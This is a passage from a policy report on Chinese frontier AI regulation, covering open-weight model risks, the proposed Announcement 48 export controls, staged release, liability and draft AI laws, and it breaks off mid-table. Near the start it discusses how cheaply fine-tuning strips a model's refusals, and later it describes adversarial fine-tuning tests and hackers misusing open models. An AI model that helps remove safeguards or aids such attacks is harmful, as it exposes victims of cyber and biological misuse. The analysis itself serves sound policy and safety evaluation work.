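At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, that is about four chip-hours, or $10. The actual cost would be higher, because holding a model of this size in memory takes dozens of chips, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the $36 million spent on the original training. The EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model is a third of the original computation, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP here. The person who removed the safeguards would have used about a millionth of that, so they would have none of a provider's duties.

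Liability is also harder to assign. A developer might publish a model, a hobbyist might remove its refusals, a hosting company might offer the altered version, and a criminal might use it to attack a hospital. The developer didn't make the alteration, the hobbyist cannot pay for the damage, the host may not have known, and the criminal may be abroad. China's filing procedure has a similar gap. A company that hosts an open model for Chinese users has to file, but a developer that only publishes the weights appears not to.

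Attackers already use models whose weights are published. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This finding establishes that the model was misused, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

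### What openness provides

Outsiders can study an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a hosted one. They can examine its internal workings, repeat an experiment on the same version and run tests the developer left out. This matters in China because developers there publish few safety results. But if researchers find a serious flaw, they can only warn people about the copies already in use.

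Open weights give businesses more control over costs and data, because they can run the model on their own servers and adapt it to their work. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model. Open weights still give small companies an alternative to the few developers that can afford to train a frontier model.

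Publishing weights is also a commercial strategy for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk argues that they gave up some revenue by doing so but gained trust, recognition and users worldwide. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites the industry ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also reports that customers of OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, sent 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models from 9 to 15 November, the 29th week in a row that China ranked first there.

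These figures come from the Communist Party's newspaper and describe an industry it wants to promote. Neither measures the number of users, since one company may download the same model thousands of times and OpenRouter is a single platform. But developers abroad clearly do build on Chinese models. The newspaper cites Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that developers in Singapore based on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies that publish their models' weights can still earn income by charging for hosting and fine-tuning.

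### Lighter duties, warnings and the release of GLM-5.3

Chinese legal scholars have generally wanted to protect open-source developers. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law would exempt people from liability if they supply some of the code for AI development as free, open-source software and clearly explain its functions and risks. Someone who provides a complete AI system as free, open-source software could have their liability reduced or removed, but only if they show that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

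The condition gives developers a reason to take precautions, but the benefit depends on the standards. If a standard covers only harmful content, a developer could meet it and escape liability for a model that is very good at attacking networks, which would leave victims of an attack with even fewer people to sue.

TC260 has been more worried about misuse. Version 2.0 of its safety framework, from 2025, warned that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to the products built on it and that published weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. These warnings impose no duty on developers.

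Some developers now share the concern. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm. Tencent had just reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer delays publishing the weights while defenders prepare. It gave the organisations that Z.ai warned, but not others, a chance to make repairs before attackers had their own copies of the model. To judge whether the delay was long enough, a regulator would need to know how many of the warned organisations had finished their repairs by August.

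### What Announcement 48 would control

The Chinese measure that affects open weights most directly is Announcement 48, the export-control proposal of October 2026. Of its 23 AI entries, Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six bans and 17 licence requirements. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an international law firm, lists them in detail. The main ones are:

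| Proposed treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Tools that generate malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if they can attack critical systems |
| Export banned | Models trained on "core data" and offered as services |
| Export banned | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure |
| Licence needed | Core technology of models that pass the test of computation, size or rank |
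| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data", with some exceptions |
| Licence needed | High-performing AI tools that help find software flaws |
| Licence needed | Some technology for agents, chip design and clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Besides the weights, core technology includes key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. Chinese developers usually keep their training code and data pipelines private even when they publish the weights, so an open release gives people abroad only part of this technology.

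How a model reaches foreign users also matters. The commerce ministry explained its approach in the answers that accompanied the announcement:

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
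| Other local deployment abroad | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry's exemption for online access fits this test, because a foreign customer who uses a model through a website receives answers but not the weights. The exemption for lightweight versions on devices is harder to explain, because some version of the weights does leave China. How much that exemption matters in practice will depend on how the final rules define "lightweight".

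An automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports the export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that companies cannot rely on these simplified procedures until the final catalogue and its detailed rules are in force. The procedures would also apply only to restricted technology, so a developer could not use an automatic licence to publish a model that the draft bans from export.

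The registration duty took effect immediately, on 16 October. A company must register through the ministry's online system before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The duty also covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

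According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a duty. The ministry gains information about exports while it is still deciding which ones to license. But developers also have a reason to publish quickly, according to ChinaTalk, because the controls will not cover models published before the final rules.

### Whether publishing new weights is an export

People in any country, including China, can obtain published weights, possibly without signing a contract with the developer. The events listed as triggering registration include sales, licences and changes of control, but not open release. Akin therefore considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

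Publishing a covered model appears to count as an export. The ministry lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that would get automatic licences, and an activity that isn't an export would need no licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) similarly places models that are already open outside the controls and describes future open releases as eligible for automatic licences. In South Korea, OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* also treats a new release as an export.

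The exclusion for public technology fits older releases better than new ones, because it refers to technology that has "already" (已) become public. A developer could object that the exclusion always applies, since weights are public from the moment it uploads them, but then the automatic licence for open-sourcing would have no purpose.

It is less certain whether the temporary registration duty applies to models with published weights. An open licence permits people abroad to use the model, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing weights as an example of an activity that companies must register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

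Companies seem to have chosen the cautious reading. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. The duty to register had begun six days earlier, so registration did not delay them long. However, the account mentions both activities together, and the overseas licensing alone would have required registration.

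The final rules seem most likely to treat new covered weights as an export but let the developer publish them almost immediately after reporting the export. The ministry should still state this explicitly, because a form that requires a recipient and a destination makes little sense for a file anyone can download.

### Security and industrial motives

The ministry mainly cites security. It says criminals or other non-state groups could use AI tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that oversight would also keep AI under human control. This explanation is convincing for the ban on attack tools, since such tools can do great damage and have few harmless uses.

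The entries for leading models, chips and computing clusters look more like industrial policy. ChinaTalk classes them as mainly intended to protect intellectual property. It puts the rules on training data and cyber tools under state security, and those on agents between the two categories. China has used the catalogue as industrial policy before, when it added battery technologies in July 2025. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took that addition as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those technologies.

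In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk explains that under the rule on foreign control, a similar sale in future would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

Chinese leaders do not separate the two motives as sharply. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. But the difference between the motives affects what the rules can achieve. A developer might need an ordinary licence to deploy a covered model on one foreign hospital's servers, but could get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals. A safety rule should be stricter about publication. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, because an open release builds Chinese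 influence and gives no foreign rival exclusive control.

### After the consultation closed

The comment period ended on 15 November 2026. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* defended the proposal as a routine exercise of a right every state has, and repeated that most AI technology would remain free to export. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treated the changes as a proposal.

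Developers differed on whether to publish their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, which was notable because Qwen had been among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after reducing the model's offensive cyber abilities. People's Daily described it as the largest open model in the world by parameter count and praised the release as part of China's lead in open models.

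Bloomberg connects these decisions to the government's proposal, but the evidence for that is limited. Z.ai took its precautions two months before the proposal appeared, and Alibaba may have withheld its best model for commercial reasons. The proposal also did not stop the Kimi release, in which a company published a model of more than 2 trillion parameters.

### Treatment in Europe and the United States

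The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A model qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, and the developer publishes the weights with information about the architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that the developer charges for does not qualify. Developers of qualifying models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers keep for the authorities and for companies building on their models. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

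The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The 2.4-trillion-parameter example model is above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so its developer would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents even if it published the weights. This limit is sensible because a free licence does not make a dangerous model safer. But incident reporting will be difficult when the developer cannot see who uses the model.

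California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no general exemption for open weights. A large developer must publish a framework and report on a new model whether it hosts the model or releases the weights. Neither law bans publishing weights. The federal AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

Legislators can adapt a shutdown duty to published weights, as they did in an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which spared them an impossible duty. It also treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model if someone used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the changes, but this threshold was far too high to catch anyone who merely removed safeguards. The blocking power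 that senators discussed in September 2026 would have applied to open weights at a more useful time, before anyone could download the model.

### Ways to decide on a release

Staged release works best against cyberattacks, because defenders can repair the flaws a model finds. Suppose 10,000 organisations have a flaw and half of those still exposed fix it each month. Waiting three months would reduce the number exposed to 1,250, while waiting another three would protect only about 1,100 more. The developer could check defenders' progress at each stage and set the release date accordingly. A few months' delay helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can update the human body against a new pathogen the way they update software. The evidence for staged release is also still thin, and GLM-5.3 is only one case.

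A regulator could also require tests after adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible. This is a much more realistic test for open weights than asking the original model to misbehave, because it measures what the model could do once an attacker has removed its safeguards. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that even the fine-tuned version scored lower on tests of biological and cyber risk than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level.

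The result supported release, but it came from the company that wanted to publish the model, and attackers may later find better training methods. A state could have its own evaluators repeat the fine-tuning. It could also set a minimum budget for the developer's own fine-tuning, so that a half-hearted attempt would not pass.

If the fine-tuned model is dangerous, the developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge as well as the willingness to share it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, 30 times the amount in the example above. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the request.

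Filtering is probably less effective against cyberattacks, since the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training data balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. Regulators should therefore not rely on the reductions in the cyber capabilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro until they have tested whether those reductions persist after fine-tuning.

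A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much harm a new model would enable beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most earlier research on misuse had not made this comparison. OpenAI made it for gpt-oss and concluded that the models might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

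The approach prevents a regulator from blocking a model that adds nothing to an attacker's options. Its weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. If each of ten successive models is 5% more capable than the one before, every release looks minor, yet the last is 63% more capable than the starting point. A regulator can correct this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

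Withholding the weights of models above a capability threshold is the most cautious option. The developer can still sell access online, as Alibaba does with its newest flagship, or limit the model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This lets the developer monitor users and withdraw the model, but researchers and small companies lose most of the benefits of openness. The protection lasts only until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model.

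Such a threshold is easier to defend if it applies to the fine-tuned version of a model and is based on specific abilities, such as completing the 32-step network attack, rather than size. If a result is borderline, the weights should stay private until further tests settle the matter, because a mistaken release cannot be undone, while a mistaken delay sets a developer back some months.

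## One AI law or many separate rules

A state can pass one comprehensive statute that sets out duties to test a model, register it or report an accident. It can also pass a short basic law and leave the details to later regulations, or issue a separate rule or standard for each problem. China has so far regulated AI through separate rules, but Chinese scholars have written several drafts of a single law, and in November 2026 the government promised to speed up work on one.

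### What the legal form changes

Separate rules are usually faster to adopt than a single AI law. China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect four months after the cyberspace regulator published a draft in April 2023. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it.

Chinese regulators worked almost as quickly on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, they published a draft in December 2025 and a final text in April 2026, which took effect in July. The final text narrowed the scope and softened some requirements that companies would have found hard to meet. But the rule covers only companions, so a company whose model can break into networks has no duties under it unless the company also sells companions.

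| Legal form | Speed | Certainty for developers | Coverage of frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive statute | Slow to pass and to amend | High once it is in force | Broad, but limited to what the drafters foresaw |
| Basic law with later regulations | Quicker to pass, with details to follow | Low until the regulations appear | Good only if the law tells the government to write frontier rules |
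| Separate rules and standards | Fast | Clear on each subject, unclear where rules overlap | Limited to risks that already have a rule |

Overlapping rules are a practical problem in China. For example, a developer that trains a model for its own staff has to compare the filing rules with the ethics measures to learn that it may need an ethics review but not a filing. A single statute could define developers, providers and users once, for all purposes.

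The form also limits what a Chinese rule can contain. Ministries cannot create a permit requirement on their own, and their power to set fines is limited. Under a 2021 State Council notice, a ministry that regulates a subject no law yet covers can normally set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. That would pay for about half an hour on a cluster of 10,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour. Existing laws allow much higher fines, but only for conduct they already prohibit. A ministry could therefore lack a serious penalty for breaking its rules on dangerous capabilities, even if the rules themselves were excellent.

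Standards are usually weaker still, because most are voluntary. China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to an industry ministry figure reported in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That many standards can give companies detailed technical guidance, but the count is little evidence of how well they cover the most dangerous models.

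### Europe and South Korea as test cases

The EU chose a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring, and sets duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators settled the duties for models with systemic risk in the final negotiations of 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely used. If they had finished two years earlier, the Act would probably not have covered frontier models.

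The Act also ran into delays after its adoption. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025 and stayed in force. Frontier rules can therefore remain in force while other parts of a comprehensive law are delayed, if they have their own timetable.

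Before the delay, the Chinese scholars Xu and Zhang (2024) drew a different lesson from Europe in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*. They recommended combining a general law with specific rules, so that the common principles would be stable while oversight of each use could change. They wanted clear safety limits, but warned against harming industry by treating too many matters as security problems.

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes close to this model. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies whose systems exceed a computation threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to prepare for safety incidents. The act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without returning to parliament.

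So a short law can include a real duty specific to frontier AI. Enforcement is the weak point, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It is too early to tell whether developers will change their practices.

### Three drafts by Chinese scholars

China has no official bill to compare with these laws. Caixin noted on 4 November 2026 that the country still had no dedicated national AI statute. The best-known drafts are by legal scholars, who cannot introduce a bill themselves, and the wording of these drafts does not bind the government.

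The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published the first draft AI law in August 2023 and has revised it several times. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), describes it in a note as an unofficial scholars' draft. The second draft is Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law worked on it with scholars from five other universities and an engineer from the industry ministry's research institute. Scholars at Nanjing University released the third, the AI Basic Law, on 9 April 2026. A group at Zhejiang University released a fourth in October, according to a Caixin headline.

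| | CASS Model AI Law | 2024 scholars' draft | Nanjing AI Basic Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Comprehensive statute | Comprehensive statute | Short basic law |
| Systems with the strictest rules | Products on a negative list, which need a permit | "Critical AI" (Articles 50–57) | Prohibited uses and high-risk activities (Articles 25–26) |
| Treatment of frontier models | Extreme risks of foundation models, in the plans for version 4.0 | Critical above thresholds for computation, parameters or scale of use; alignment duty in Article 77 | High-risk if certain capabilities may trigger systemic risk |
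| Who has duties | Developers and providers | Developers, providers and users | Developers, providers, deployers and users (Articles 29–36) |
| Main choice left for later | What goes on the list | The thresholds | Most of the detailed duties |

#### The CASS draft

The first version of the CASS draft dealt with loss of control only as a principle. IT之家's *全国首个《人工智能法示范法 1.0（专家建议稿）》发布* (2023) reproduces Article 4, which requires AI developers, providers and users to ensure that humans can always supervise and control the AI. Version 1.0 also proposed a national AI authority and a clause that would excuse people who had carried out their duties diligently. Such a principle can help a court interpret the law, but it doesn't specify which tests a developer should run.

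The plans for version 4.0 are more specific. *AI Safety in China #26* describes an article in which the CASS group set out ten changes, without yet releasing the full text. The fourth would require developers to monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models and take technical measures against catastrophic crises from loss of control or cascading failures. The sixth would extend the requirements to agents.

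The CASS group's requirements would cover a model's whole life, including early warning and emergency response. This is a large change from 2023 and brings the draft much closer to what the IDAIS scientists proposed.

#### Critical AI in the 2024 draft

The 2024 draft has the most detailed duties of the three. Suppose that the authorities designate a new model as critical AI because of its size. Under Article 53, its provider has seven working days from the notice to register on a national platform. The authority then has 30 working days to accept the filing or ask for more material. Articles 52 to 56 require the developer and the provider to:

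- set up a dedicated safety unit and name a responsible person, whose contact details they publish;
- assess the system's risks at least once a year and report to the authority;
- tell users about risks they find;
- prepare an emergency plan and activate it immediately when an incident occurs.

Under Article 62, the authority can inspect a critical system at random, test it and, when necessary, commission a third-party audit. China's current rules contain nothing comparable for frontier models.

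One weakness is that the deadline for registration starts with the designation, and nothing in these articles stops the provider from offering the model in the meantime. Article 42 requires a risk assessment before the release of any AI product and another after significant changes. The assessment covers bias, effects on the public interest and on individuals, ethics review and the adequacy of safeguards, but a developer could complete it without testing whether the model can help with a biological weapon.

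Article 77 partly fills this gap. Developers of general AI must use value alignment and other technical means to make their systems safe and trustworthy. They must also regularly assess safety based on each system's risks and capabilities, and report the results.

Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields. Many existing chatbots fit that definition, so the duty could apply to them whatever their size, even though the English translation of the heading uses "AGI", which suggests a distant technology. The article imposing this duty is only one sentence long and sets no test, interval or maximum risk.

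Article 95 excludes AI research, free and open-source AI, and personal use, and leaves military AI to separate rules. The research exclusion could matter most for unreleased models, because a company might describe almost any work on them as research. The drafters could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to work below the critical AI thresholds.

#### The Nanjing basic law

The 2026 Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on regulating risk, promoting innovation and using AI in the public sector. The Nanjing draft is the first of the four, so Article 2 leaves most details to later rules.

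According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Article 25 would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security, serve terrorism, seriously violate human dignity or manipulate minors. It would also ban unlawful discrimination and large-scale surveillance. A ban on terrorist use applies to the terrorist and does little to make developers check beforehand whether their models would be useful to terrorists.

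The developer's duties depend more on Article 26, which lists high-risk activities. Most of the list concerns where people use AI, such as courts, schools, hospitals and critical infrastructure. The last group instead covers a system's capabilities for large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis, social mobilisation or cross-border diffusion that may trigger systemic risk.

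These capabilities reflect China's long-standing concern with the spread of information. They do not include designing a pathogen or attacking a network, though a regulator might classify an autonomous attacker as "automated decision-making". The planned statute on risk regulation could name such abilities directly. Until the legislature passed that second law, frontier developers would have broad duties and little guidance on how to meet them.

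### Liability and penalties

Chinese courts already decide AI disputes without an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 24 articles of guidance for lower courts. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) points out that the court based the guidance on existing laws because China had no dedicated AI law.

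Under this guidance, a person who causes harm with AI is normally liable only if at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. To judge fault, a court considers how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, and what the developer did and could technically have done to prevent harm. It also considers how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the company that runs the chatbot. The hospital must show that the company was at fault, but the company holds the test results and logs. If the company refuses without good reason to hand over key electronic data, the court can infer that the data would hurt the company's case. This helps only if the data exists, and a company that never tested for cyberattacks has little to hand over. Rules that make companies liable for defective products without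 proof of fault are unlikely to help, because the guidance applies them to AI products in physical form, such as robots.

Under Article 85 of the 2024 draft, a provider of ordinary AI would be liable if it had failed to meet its obligations under the law, while a provider of critical AI would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault. This would change the hospital's position considerably, because the company would have to produce evidence that it had tested the model, maintained its safeguards and responded to warnings. The company would therefore have a reason to do those things and keep records of them, even if no regulator ever inspected it.

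If the attacker used another company's product built on the model, Article 90 of the draft makes that company liable first. The provider of the underlying model shares the liability if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing, unless the model is open source. Article 89 allows punitive damages in serious cases against someone who knew of a significant safety risk and failed to act.

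Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up with 1 billion yuan in assets causes 10 billion yuan in damage, its victims recover at most a tenth of their losses. Requiring insurance would help, but Article 26 of the draft only encourages companies to buy it. This is a fairly strong reason not to replace pre-release testing with liability.

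The draft's administrative fines depend on how serious the violation is:

| Violation | Company | Individuals responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after a warning | Loses illegal income | No fine |
| Company refuses to correct it | Up to 1 million yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Serious circumstances | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and a possible ban from senior posts |

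In serious cases, the authorities could also suspend the business or have its licence revoked. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, a 5% fine would be 500 million yuan, or about $69 million. China's Personal Information Protection Law contains the same formula, and regulators have used it. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under that law and two others. A developer that refuses to correct an ordinary violation would face a much smaller fine of about $140,000.

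Article 93 would let the authorities reduce or waive penalties for companies that have an effective compliance system, cooperate and correct their mistakes. The National Data Administration proposed a similar but narrower rule in its draft opinions on data for AI, published on 26 November 2026. According to IT之家, a company that takes reasonable and necessary measures against harmful output could use them as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability. This will affect companies' conduct only if they know what "reasonable" means, and no standard defines it for dangerous capabilities.

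### The dispute over timing

Chinese experts disagree about whether the country should pass a comprehensive AI law now. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed it. One argued that "conditions are not ripe" for unified national legislation, and the other called a systematic AI law "not advisable". Their reason was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

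Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University make this case at greater length in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that AI in a hospital and AI in a video game carry very different risks, so rules for each sector can be more precise. Court decisions, local laws and pilot programmes can also provide experience for a national law. For the next three to five years, they would concentrate on data, intellectual property and liability. They would also move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level legislation "when appropriate", which would make them easier to enforce.

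An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), objects more to the motive for early legislation. It argues that anxiety about risk leads people to demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation, as if AI were one uniform thing. It attributes many of the risks to a mismatch between ability (能) and intelligence (智), the two characters in the Chinese word for intelligence, and argues that the law should match both to the task instead of working through a list of dangers.

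Zhang Linghan, who helped write the 2024 draft, also sees advantages in the present approach. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) writes that rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems distinguish China. In 2025 she co-wrote an article in *Science* with Yue Zhu, Zhou Hui of CASS and others. They described China's emerging regulation as six pillars that together emphasise legal exemptions, efficient court decisions and experimental requirements, while guarding against extreme risks. They also called for clearer and simpler rules.

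Scholars who want the law to cover extreme risks reply that the risks are changing. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law argued this in an article on ten research topics, summarised in *AI Safety in China #26*. It wrote that more capable AI shifts risks from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and included misuse and loss of control among these risks. The group called for a legal framework with technical safety standards for frontier AI, early warning, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. Chinese state media shared the article widely.

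These positions only partly follow institutional lines. Zhi works at the same CASS institute as Zhou Hui, who led the work on its model law. Drafters from the two older groups have also cooperated for some time. In 2024 several of them published a joint symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote that most academics had come to favour faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. The two groups' newer work overlaps in both authors and content.

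The argument about rigidity is persuasive for technical details but much weaker for powers and procedures. If China had passed a law in 2023 with a fixed parameter threshold, it would probably have needed to amend that law by now. But an authority's right to inspect a developer, see its test results and order a repair will not become obsolete when training methods improve. A legislature could put those powers in the law and leave numerical thresholds to regulators, as South Korea did.

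Learning from experience has a similar limit. Courts and pilot programmes produce plenty of evidence about frequent, small harms, such as defamation or faulty advice, but they can't produce much about catastrophes unless one happens. For catastrophic risks, governments have to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and reasoning, and waiting for more court cases will not add much evidence.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a system would be difficult to build from voluntary standards, though it need not be a single law.

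### What the government has promised

China's State Council listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article, in force since January 2026, supports basic research and better ethics rules but creates no new duties for developers.

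Official statements then became more ambitious in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. In May her deputy, Wu Zeng, went further, naming comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to a Merits & Tree headline.

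The fullest statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the planning agency. According to Caixin, Wang said China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) as the main structure of its AI rules. The government would also improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and establish safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle. This is close to Xu and Zhang's combination of a general law and specific rules.

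According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* (2026), Wang also said that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would review the rules regularly and change provisions that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which let them test products under supervision with more room for mistakes.

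Standards for the whole life of a model could matter a great deal for frontier risks because, unlike the filing procedure, they could apply during training and to models that a company uses only internally. Regular reviews would also partly answer the objection that a law is too rigid. But Wang named no dangerous capability, threshold or power to stop a release. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026), from the South Korean broadcaster, cites Bloomberg's interpretation that the plans reflect official awareness that AI could escape control or be used in cyberattacks. That may be right, but the plans would also fit a law mainly about data, consumer protection and economic growth.

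The government has meanwhile continued with separate measures. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* (2026) reported that the State Council, at a meeting on 16 October, called for AI policies graded by industry and for better risk assessment. The data administration's draft opinions appeared three weeks after Wang's statement.

No official had published an AI bill or a date for one by early December 2026. The Personal Information Protection Law is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps could take. The legislature first considered it in October 2020 and adopted it in August 2021, and it took effect that November. If an AI bill introduced in January 2027 moved at the same speed, developers would have to comply from early 2028.

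## Which public bodies oversee developers

A public body that applies an AI law needs people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, the legal authority to act on their judgement, and enough political weight to prevail over a large company or a rival ministry. Few governments have put all three in one body. The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know most about testing models lack the authority to give orders, and officials with that authority have little experience of testing.

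China, the EU, Britain and the United States have each arranged oversight differently:

| Body | Mandate | Staff and money | Access to models | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, data and algorithms | Relies on outside institutes for much of its AI expertise | Tests public services before launch | Can order corrections and suspend services |
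| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, among other tasks | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents and access | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal, through the Commission |
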